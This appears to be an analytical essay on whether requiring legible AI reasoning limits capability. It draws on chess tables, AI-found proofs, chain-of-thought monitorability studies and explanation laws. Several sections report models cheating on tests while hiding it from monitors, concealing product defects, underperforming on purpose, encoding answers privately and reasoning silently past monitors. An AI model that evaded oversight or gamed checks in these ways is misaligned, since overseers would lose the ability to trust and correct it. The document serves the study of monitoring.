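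Opaque reasoning also has disadvantages. *13 Arguments* notes that developers train ordinary Transformers efficiently by processing all the words of a passage at once. They lose this advantage if each step has to wait for the internal result of the previous one. Models also learn from an enormous amount of text in which people have written out their reasoning, and no comparable collection of opaque thoughts exists. One commenter adds that a model could examine its own written reasoning, find the mistake, and learn from a corrected version, which would be harder with opaque reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore work better at a given budget, even though opaque reasoning would be more capable with unlimited resources.

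Writing reasoning out as tokens doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. The 1,930 tokens, for example, would be a list of numbers that no person could interpret. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the model solves hard problems by writing out the operations of a simple computer, such as reading a symbol, changing it and moving one place to the left. A patient person could check every step and still not know what the computation was for.

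Whether a model could say the same things in words that people understand is a separate question. Yudkowsky thinks an advanced system's thoughts would be so alien that they wouldn't translate well into human ones. *Reflections on Neuralese* is more cautious and says that most opaque states may have no translation that is both compact and faithful. If they are right, requiring a model to reason in writing would add overhead without capping its capability, but requiring writing that people can follow might cap it. Chess is a good place to look for evidence, because machines have been far better at it than people for decades.

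### Chess

Chess endgame tables give perfect play for every position with few enough pieces. Programmers build them backwards, listing every checkmate, then every position from which one side can reach a checkmate in one move, and so on. The tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions. A person looking at one position a second would need more than 13 million years to see them all.

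The longest forced checkmate in these tables takes 549 moves. Each of the winner's moves has a simple justification, which is that it brings mate at least one move closer whatever the opponent replies. But nobody can explain the win as a whole. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster would play a shorter one, of 262 moves, no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

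People can learn some of what the tables contain. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a king and queen against a computer that had a king and rook and chose its moves from a table. He had 50 moves to win a position that perfect play wins in 31, and he failed. After studying for a couple of weeks, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. Nobody has done anything similar with the 549-move win.

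Perfect play in such positions is therefore the clearest existing example of a capability beyond what people can follow. A law that allowed only chess machines whose reasons a person could explain would rule out these wins unless somebody discovered a pattern in them. Yet the moves are among the most reliable in chess, since a program can check every table entry against its neighbours. The example doesn't show how many tasks outside chess are like this. The tables exist because chess has exact rules and a finite number of positions, and few real problems have either.

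Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, played better once it stopped relying only on readable rules to judge positions. It looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Until 2020 it scored them with a formula that programmers had written by hand, with terms for factors such as material, king safety and pawn structure. That year its developers added a small neural network to do the scoring. In their tests, this raised Stockfish's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by about 90 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against the weaker version. The developers removed the hand-written formula entirely in 2023.

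At first, the old version could probably have made up the difference by thinking for longer. If, as a guess, each doubling of thinking time was worth 60 points, it would have needed about 2.8 times as long, so the formula imposed a tax in thinking time. Developers then kept improving the network, and the old version would have needed more and more time to match it. With unlimited time, either version could search every line to the end of the game and play perfectly, so strictly the formula never imposed a ceiling. But that search would take more computation than anyone could ever run, so the formula became a ceiling in practice.

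The change reduced legibility less than it may seem. People could read the old Stockfish's design, but it examined millions of positions a second, so no one could have followed how it chose a move, even with the formula in front of them.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, provides the best evidence that people can learn from play unlike their own. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in the program's internal numbers that separated the sequences of moves it preferred from those it rejected. They discarded patterns that a weaker version of the network couldn't learn from examples and those already found in human games. Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the remaining patterns, and all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind after studying AlphaZero's solutions to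 the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice alone may account for some of the improvement. The researchers had also selected ideas that were likely to be teachable, so the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They are evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's concepts, even without an explanation in words. If there is a limit to what people can understand here, it is above what the best players knew before they learned from AlphaZero, and further study may raise it.

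### The mathematics of 2026

A program can beat a human player who doesn't understand why its moves are good. Mathematicians, however, usually want to know why a theorem is true, so they have looked more closely at whether people can follow what AI produces. In each of the five results below, all from the last three months of 2026, AI did much of the work and a computer has checked a formal proof.

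| Result | What its authors released | How well people could follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the invariant subspace problem | A five-page paper and a Lean proof | Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it |
| Breakdown of smooth flow in the Euler equations for fluids | A paper and a Lean proof | Written for human readers |
| The same for the Navier–Stokes equations | A rough paper and a Lean proof | Strategy broadly clear, but the proof needs proper writing up |
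| Unique Games Conjecture | A paper and a Lean proof | A specialist couldn't read it without AI help |
| Riemann hypothesis | A Lean proof only | Nobody could say why it works |

The middle column hardly varies, while the right-hand column ranges from a short paper to complete bafflement. The certainty of a result is evidently a poor guide to how well people understand it. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks on the Riemann proof, told NPR that neither he nor anyone else understood it. Still, he was more confident that it was correct than he had been about any other proof.

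Experts failed for decades to solve the invariant subspace problem, but the answer Claude found was short and they could read it. The problem asks whether every well-behaved operator, a rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller subspace within itself. Claude's counterexample is an operator that doesn't. The Russian journalist Alexander Antipov (2026) headlined the result *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the formal proof from scratch, ran it through three independent checkers, and confirmed that its statement matched the original problem.

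Readers had much more trouble with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no practical method can do even slightly better than the standard approximate ones. OpenAI released the proof in October together with hundreds of other results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she calls the central construction "alien craziness" and says that the paper leaves much unclear and cites irrelevant work. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra for a reasonable statement of what one component achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

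Moshkovitz seems to have found the proof hard to follow for two reasons. Its construction was new and strange, which might reflect a real difference between human and machine concepts, and it was also badly written, which a better editor could fix. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a tool that people in the field already know. If it does, the first proof was hard to follow because of how the model happened to find it, and people may be able to follow a different proof of the same theorem.

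Other mathematicians recognised the ideas in the solutions they saw. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The model had applied familiar ideas where nobody had thought to use them.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (November 2026) ranked three of the results by how "digested" they were, with Riemann last. The word implies a process that takes time and has an end. It is too early to know whether he is right. By early December, mathematicians had had about two months with the Unique Games proof and about two weeks with the Riemann proof, and human proofs have taken longer than that to absorb.

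Even if people can eventually understand each result, they may not be able to understand all of them. OpenAI released 372 major results in one day. If each took one mathematician a year to understand, the batch would occupy 372 mathematicians for a year, and the next batch might arrive within weeks. A rule that required understanding before use would then limit how many results people could use each year, even if none was too hard to understand. The transcripts from Hugging Face raised the same problem. Neither of the standard accounts of a ceiling includes this limit, but it may be the first one that matters for a company running thousands of agents.

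In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the pace in a declaration that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they regard solving problems as a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. They fear that a rush to settle whether statements are true will damage the slower work of explaining, simplifying and teaching. Nguyen replied that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed many times.

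The medallists' complaint shows why certification doesn't give people everything they want from a legible proof. But the complaint is about the value of mathematics, and a proof isn't dangerous merely because nobody understands it. People can safely use a theorem without knowing how its prover was thinking, which is true of few other products.

### Results and the search for them

Readers of the five-page paper can follow why the counterexample works, but not the search that produced it. The paper leaves out how Claude found the counterexample, how many other constructions failed, and what made this one seem promising.

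Human work is often like this too. *13 Arguments* quotes Albert Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, which relied on signs and images he could combine at will. Physicists could still follow his papers, and a law confining him to ideas he could reach in sentences would have helped no one.

A strict legibility requirement covers the search, so it would ban a model that found the five-page proof through long opaque reasoning. That would be a loss with little gain in safety. A rule that required only the result to be followable would avoid this. Much of the argument for a ceiling would also no longer apply, because people would only have to understand answers, which are usually much shorter than the work of finding them.

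Checking a result without the search that produced it works when the result contains its own justification and does nothing until someone has checked it. Computer code often fails the first condition. The Underhanded C Contest, which ran for about a decade, gave prizes for programs that looked innocent to a careful reader but secretly did something malicious. Reviewers who see only such a program may approve it, while a record of how its author developed it would probably reveal the trick. Overseers therefore have reason to want the search as well for code that will run on important systems, or a proof that the code has the properties they care about.

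An agent working live fails the second condition, because its actions take effect before anyone can inspect them. Overseers can certify some limits in advance, such as which files the agent may open, but within those limits they can judge it only by its reasoning and actions. If people's ability to follow reasoning does run out, a legibility rule would be hardest to satisfy by other means in this kind of work.

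## What measurements on current models show

Measurements on today's models can show how much capability they lose when their reasoning must be readable, and whether that loss is growing. They can't prove that a cap exists, but they could reveal signs of one, such as a loss that persists however much developers spend.

### Early estimates of the cost

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. They rewarded the solver when its solution was correct and convinced the verifier. They also trained a "sneaky" solver to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the verifier could learn to detect them. People checking the honest solver's work under time pressure became more accurate as the solver's training went on. But the solver gained less accuracy than it did when rewarded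 for correctness alone. Training for checkable solutions therefore reduced the accuracy gained from a fixed amount of training, but this comparison can't show whether more training or a larger model would have closed the gap.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a smaller loss in 2025 for its reasoning model R1. An earlier version, trained without examples of readable reasoning, tended to mix languages in its chain of thought. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but the company kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. This is a fairly clear case of a developer accepting a small loss in performance for legibility, although the measure of legibility is crude, since a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still make no sense.

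Arun Jose's 2025 study of 14 reasoning models found that many of them wrote partly unintelligible reasoning before giving a clear answer. When Jose made a model continue from only the readable part of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%. This drop measures how much the model relied on the text he removed, and a model trained to reason readably from the start might not have needed that text. Jose also sampled repeated answers to the same questions and found no correlation between how readable the reasoning was and how well the model did. His results don't show that requiring legible reasoning lowers or caps capability, but a developer with such a model would lose accuracy by deleting the unreadable text to comply with a legibility requirement.

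Developers give up some capability to keep reasoning legible, partly because they have to avoid certain training methods. OpenAI researchers called this a "monitorability tax" in *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper about rewarding agents partly on a monitor's verdict on their chain of thought. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they kept cheating on their tasks and stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Developers may therefore have to forgo this training, including the improvement it brings at first.

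*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model's reasoning can become less informative even when training scores only how safe its answers look. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too, and such reasoning may earn more reward because it makes a safe answer more likely to follow. Models trained with changes meant to counter both effects did better than ordinarily trained models on both monitorability and the task itself.

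*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for that. But letting models write at greater length during training could reduce this benefit even when it improved performance, and reasoning was consistently harder to monitor on harder tasks. A developer who wanted the full benefit might have to accept a somewhat weaker model. This tradeoff deserves attention because a legibility requirement matters most on hard tasks, but it doesn't show that any level of performance is out of reach.

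### Paying in computation

Most of these studies measure different things, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI tried to provide a common measure in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the source of the earlier example of replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cheat. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, if a model reasoned honestly in French, a monitor that couldn't process French couldn't use that reasoning to predict the model's behavior.

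The researchers used three kinds of test. In the first, they changed the model's instructions, such as by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In the second, they set problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and asked the monitor which one the model had taken. In the third, the outcome showed what the model must have done. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the finished program passes every test, the model must have cheated.

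Each monitor's score was the share of cases of misbehavior it caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

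Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Switching to the smaller model sometimes reduced capability slightly, in addition to requiring more computation. The researchers also asked a model follow-up questions after it had finished a task and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about those questions. This substantially improved monitorability in many of the tests. It requires extra computation, but it can't make the original answer worse because the task is already finished.

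These are taxes whose size a developer can choose. Monitors also cost money to run. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". The overview gives no figure, so the resulting delay can't be calculated with the earlier formula.

*Monitoring Monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models of 2025. At the time, this was a reason to think that readable reasoning would survive further progress, but the evidence from 2026 is less encouraging.

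### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, according to Hashim, the technology news site The Information had reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki answered with the factor-of-two comparison to GPT-4 and did not deny that the model used recurrence. Constantin points out that the people now arguing about Astra co-wrote the 2025 warning about losing readable reasoning.

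A factor of two is small compared with the thousandfold increase in the earlier example of long opaque reasoning. Hashim reads Pachocki's figure as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. But a better-trained model may do far more at the same depth.

OpenAI's system card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. On average across these tests, Astra was harder to monitor from its chain of thought than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's.

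The part of the decline that goes away when Astra writes more looks like a tax, because a developer can run the model at a higher reasoning effort and pay for the extra text. In several tests, including one with an impossible coding task, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. In two others it did not. One of these tested whether a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions. It did, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. More text of that kind doesn't help a monitor, so a developer can't recover this part of the loss with longer reasoning alone.

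Meanwhile, Astra became easier to monitor from its actions and final answers. Some of that improvement came from quirks in the tests, but in the health questions Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. A monitor with access to everything still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. On these results, Astra would fail an outcome rule that required monitorability to stay level if the rule applied to chains of thought, but it might pass if the rule applied to actions.

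Astra also has much more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then correctly named the official the question asked about, so it must have retrieved the answer without writing anything relevant.

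When told to evade monitors, Astra seems to have succeeded only on tasks it could complete without writing out its reasoning.

UK AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed and more often unclear than earlier models' reasoning. It also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible later in long tasks. A strict legibility requirement might still allow such a model, since readers could follow its arguments even when they couldn't understand some phrases. The institute made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability, partly because it couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

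### How much Astra can do without writing

UK AISI also estimated how difficult a maths problem Astra can solve without a chain of thought. It rated competition problems by how long they take a person. A model's "time horizon" is the problem length at which it gets about half right. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data, which would let it recall answers instead of working them out.

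If both figures are right, the horizon became 8.6 times as long, or doubled about three times, within a single generation of models. In the earlier illustration of a gate, the rule allowed 60 minutes of unwritten work and the horizon doubled every 6 months. Under those assumptions, a developer would have about 24 months before reaching the limit if they started from Sol's 3.6 minutes, but less than 6 months if they started from Astra's 30.9 minutes.

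*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a second estimate, based on a wider range of tasks. It tested Astra on 37 sets of problems and puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers, who had earlier studied this ability in *Think Fast*, had estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

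This roughly agrees with UK AISI's figure and doesn't rest on competition maths alone. But Astra got at least 98% on ten of the problem sets, so the tests were mostly too easy to show where its ability ends. The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers dealt with that:

| How the researchers made the estimate | Astra's time horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 sets of short-answer problems, as they are | 150 minutes |
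| The same, plus ten invented sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, on which they assume Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
| Without the sets on which Astra's results hardly varied | About 9 minutes |

The researchers think the first figure is far too high, because they find it implausible that Astra could do many-hour tasks without writing out its reasoning. The last figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the problems Astra does best. One commenter questioned the invented tasks, since the researchers gave them zero scores by judgement, without testing. Longer tests would settle the question, but until they exist the figure is too uncertain to base a legal limit on.

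Models are clearly getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Without it, Astra solved 77% of the competition maths problems in this collection, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 1% to 55%. The gain on sudoku was much smaller, from 25% to 31%.

A horizon at which the model fails half the time may also overstate what it can do silently over a whole project. The researchers estimate that the horizon for 80% reliability is only about a minute and a half. If a plan needed ten silent steps and one mistake would ruin it, a model that got each step right half the time would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and one that got each step right 80% of the time would succeed about once in nine. A chain of thought also lets a model notice its mistakes, so working without one hurts performance especially on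 long tasks. An agent could still do several minutes' worth of silent work at each of many points in a long job, and a monitor would see only the actions in between.

The researchers also added a line of meaningless counting to each maths problem. Counting from 1 to 500 raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens apparently give the model more room to compute, so a long text can help a model reason without showing a reader how it reasoned.

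### Why better models may need to write less

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That leaves open how much those changes contributed to Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought. OpenAI found that the two abilities were correlated, and that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, while that of earlier models did not. It was still looking for the cause when it released Astra.

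In November, Pachocki and colleagues published a study of how a model's ability to do tasks without a chain of thought, and its ability to control its chain of thought, develop over its whole training. They looked at the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text written by other models. They used both abilities as indirect measures of monitorability, because a monitor has less to read when a model needs to write less, and less reason to trust what it reads when the model has more control over its writing.

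The results support Pachocki's earlier statement that better pretraining improves unwritten reasoning. Researchers use perplexity to measure how well a pretrained model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Suppose a model gives four successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

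One plausible reason for the link is that text often gives results without the working. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to produce 408 without writing any intermediate steps, so a model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at doing arithmetic this way. Similarly, learning to predict the culprit's name in a story or the next line of a proof that skips steps may improve a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning out.

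Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-written text can increase control. Their forecast that models will become harder to monitor rests on these two measures, which they call imperfect. Both measure what a model can do, and a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning where a monitor can read it. The study therefore gives the likely direction of change but no date by which chains of thought will stop being useful.

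draganover, whose evidence points the same way, wants every frontier company to publish how perplexity and unwritten ability are related in its own models. Such figures would help show how much of Astra's jump came from pretraining. Companies tend to improve many things at once, so a correlation across finished models can't separate the effect of better prediction from that of a new architecture.

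If Pachocki and colleagues are right, an outcome rule could stop a developer who had done nothing except train a better model in the usual way. Take the earlier example of a rule that requires a monitor to catch 95 of 100 attempts at sabotage. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of attempts that need written reasoning and 60% of attempts that don't, and let *s* be the share that don't. The overall share caught is

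98 − 38*s* percent,

which falls below 95% once *s* passes about 8%. These numbers are illustrative. If better pretraining raises *s* from 5% to 20%, the share caught drops from about 96% to about 90%. The developer now fails the test with the same architecture and the same monitor as before.

An architecture rule wouldn't have this effect. If GPT-4 were the reference model, the imagined limit would be three times its depth, and Astra would comply if Pachocki's figure uses the same measure. A later model of the same depth would then comply too, even if it could do ten times as much silent work. The rule wouldn't restrict scaling, but it would also miss much of the change that worries people about Astra.

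Whether the outcome rule would then act as a ceiling depends on how many silent attempts developers can catch. If they could catch 90% rather than 60% from the model's actions or internal numbers, the test would fail only when *s* passed about 38%. If they could catch 95%, it would never fail for this reason. OpenAI's card suggests that developers can often catch strongly destructive actions without a chain of thought. Subtler misconduct is harder to catch, since a model that deliberately does poor work on a safety test may appear to have made an honest mistake. A rule that covered only destructive actions might never limit scaling, while one that covered deliberate underperformance could limit it quite soon.

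OpenAI says in its system card that after a few more declines like Astra's, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is working on other methods.

### Restoring monitorability by further training

Bakker and Anwar's experiments, in which additional training made chains of thought more informative, also measured the drawbacks of that training. Their method has a model answer each question several times, then compares the probability of an answer after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all the chains for that question. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, before an adjustment for length. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward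 would be zero, because reading its chain wouldn't help anyone predict it.

A model could cheat by inventing a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "well" whenever it was about to answer B. To discourage this, a second part of the method penalises the model for changing which answer follows from a given chain of thought, though the penalty doesn't rule out such codes.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor:

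| How the reasoning was made less informative | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for short reasoning | Quality score on science questions down from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | 56% of the loss recovered on those questions, 42% on general knowledge, 24% on competition maths |
| Rewards for cheating on coding tests without alerting a monitor | Monitor catches 1.4% of cheating | Monitor catches 37.4% of cheating |
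| Documents that teach the model to conceal product defects and describe a monitor | Monitor catches 39.5% of deceptive replies | Monitor catches 93.1% of deceptive replies |

The paper's abstract overstates the recovery by describing it as "most or all" of the lost monitorability. Training recovered less than half of the loss on two of the three subjects in the first experiment, and the monitor in the second experiment still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The improvement is still substantial, and the training used no labels marking which answers were bad.

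The first experiment gives the best evidence on cost, because the researchers also measured how accurate the model was before anyone shortened its reasoning:

| Task | Original model | After shortening | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| General knowledge | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Competition maths | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

The repaired model was slightly more accurate than the shortened one on all three tasks, but its reasoning was longer. On science questions, the median chain of thought had 681 tokens in the original model, 230 after shortening and 311 after the repair, so the repair made it about 35% longer. If this raised computing costs by the same proportion, and those costs then fell threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, the repair would amount to a delay of a little over three months.

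The shortened model was a poor choice for difficult maths because it used fewer tokens but lost 19 percentage points of accuracy. In this experiment, the model became more accurate as its reasoning became more informative. This is evidence against the idea that legibility always competes with capability, at least when a developer has cut the reasoning too far.

In the coding experiment, correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mostly because the model cheated less often. The method moved it towards honest work it could already do. In the third experiment, the model's denials of product defects likewise fell from 55.6% of relevant replies to 24.5%. These are good outcomes, but they make it hard to tell how much of the improvement in monitoring came from the model revealing more about the same behaviour. The results also don't measure a legibility tax, because both models started out damaged.

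The method adds more text when a developer applies it to an undamaged model. On science questions, average reasoning grew from about 71 sentences to about 115 under the looser of two settings, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. By the same rough calculation as before, 62% more text would mean a delay of about five months. This evidence suggests that the method requires moderately more reasoning per answer, with no sign that it caps capability.

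Other training methods have also worked. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tried three, including one that rewarded models for helping a monitor reach the right verdict. Each generally improved monitorability, by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor. The paper's two scores sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks, so a developer could in principle pass a legal test on one score and fail it on the other.

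It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a model like Astra, because Bakker and Anwar worked with models far less capable than frontier models and damaged them in known ways. Their method rewards a model for writing something informative, so it could plausibly help with the part of Astra's decline that comes from short or empty chains of thought. But it did not meaningfully reduce the shortened model's control over its chain of thought. After an adjustment for length, that model obeyed instructions about its reasoning 6.1% of the time before the repair and 6–7% afterwards, about twice the original model's rate.

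The method would also leave Astra able to solve many problems silently. OpenAI is looking for training methods that would keep its future models monitorable, but says there is "real uncertainty" about whether these and its other efforts will be enough.

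## What earlier explanation rules did to the systems they covered

Nobody has yet enforced a legibility requirement against a frontier model. But American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, aircraft makers have long had to account for the code in safety-critical systems, and European law has given people rights over automated decisions since 2018. The lending rules and European data law mostly didn't shut out neural networks, though some people expected rules like these to do so. The aviation rules did shut them out of the functions where a failure would be most dangerous.

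### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies special protections when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The company responsible must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". A non-binding passage also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision.

In January 2018, four months before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos warned on Twitter that it meant "making deep learning illegal". Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) describes the argument that followed. Companies could not easily have ignored a ban, since fines could reach 4% of their worldwide turnover. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that by the same logic human intelligence would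 be illegal, since nobody can explain that either. The answer that has held up best came from Thomas Dinsmore of the software company Cloudera, who thought companies would have to explain their decisions but that this need not affect how they trained their models.

Domingos also objected to the rule on principle. In May, Synced (2018) quoted him as preferring an unexplained diagnosis to a less accurate one with an explanation. He used the same figures that Hinton later used in his surgeon example.

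Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR created a duty to explain. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018) collected their views. Sandra Wachter of Oxford thought the regulation's binding text required only general information about how a system works, and pointed out that lawmakers had declined to make a right to explanation binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought that a right to meaningful information was a right to explanation, whatever it was called.

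The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), almost seven years after the regulation took effect. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little more than that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert working for the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores the same formula had produced over the surrounding year.

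The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation and that a system's complexity was no excuse for withholding one. But it ruled that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might satisfy the law by telling her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

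Wachter and two colleagues had already proposed explanations of this kind, called counterfactuals. A lender might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. As in McCluskey's proposed tests, the lender finds such a figure by changing an input until the model's answer changes, so it doesn't have to understand how the model works. An inspector can check the explanation by entering £45,000. A lender could therefore comply even if its model were a very large neural network.

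The court's test is almost the reverse of a legibility requirement. A complete, readable record of a model's reasoning could fail it for being too long, while one sentence about an unreadable model might pass.

The GDPR bars companies from leaving decisions with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to a machine unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a 2023 ruling extended this restriction to credit scores that another company relies on heavily. The restriction rules out some uses, but it applies equally to a three-line formula and a neural network, so it doesn't depend on how opaque the system is. The duty to explain adds work, though probably not much for a company that can generate counterfactuals automatically.

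The Austrian case is weaker evidence about deep learning than it may seem. Dun & Bradstreet resisted disclosure by claiming a trade secret, not by saying that it couldn't explain its system. The expert's request for factors, values and intervals suggests that the system was an ordinary points table. The court's statement about complexity would apply to a neural network, but the case didn't test how well a company could explain one.

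### United States credit law

An American lender that refuses a credit application must tell the applicant its principal reasons. Regulations discourage giving more than four, and lenders often pick them from a standard list with entries such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders don't have to describe any scoring model they use or how it weighs each factor.

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), a federal regulator, confirmed that this duty applies even when a lender relies on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may break the law just by using a model so complex that the lender can't say why it refused someone. On paper, then, American credit law could rule out a system because its decisions can't be explained.

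The bureau withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* in May 2025, but this didn't change the statute. Two months later, Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) still advised that applicants were entitled to the specific reasons for a refusal, though not to an explanation of how the model worked internally.

It is an empirical question how much lenders would lose if they had to use models that people can read. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford built four models to predict credit card defaults, using the records of just over 600,000 people. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model rates a borrower who will default as riskier than one who won't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

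| Model | Inputs | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 44 | 0.820 | 18.0 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 19.8 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 652 | 0.871 | 12.9 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 14.0 |

The best complex model made about 28% fewer ranking mistakes than the logistic regression, whose weights a person can read directly. This gap is larger than Rudin's work on structured data would suggest. But the small neural network, which is also hard to read, did worst of all, so opacity alone did not improve ranking.

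The comparison doesn't measure what lenders gained by switching, because the logistic regression was probably more complex than the models they used before. The study also included options in between. Participating technology companies built six more models, including one that used only 20 inputs and a method meant to be easy to interpret, and another that mostly restricted each input to moving the predicted risk in one direction. All six scored at least 0.844, so each of these two closed nearly half the gap or more.

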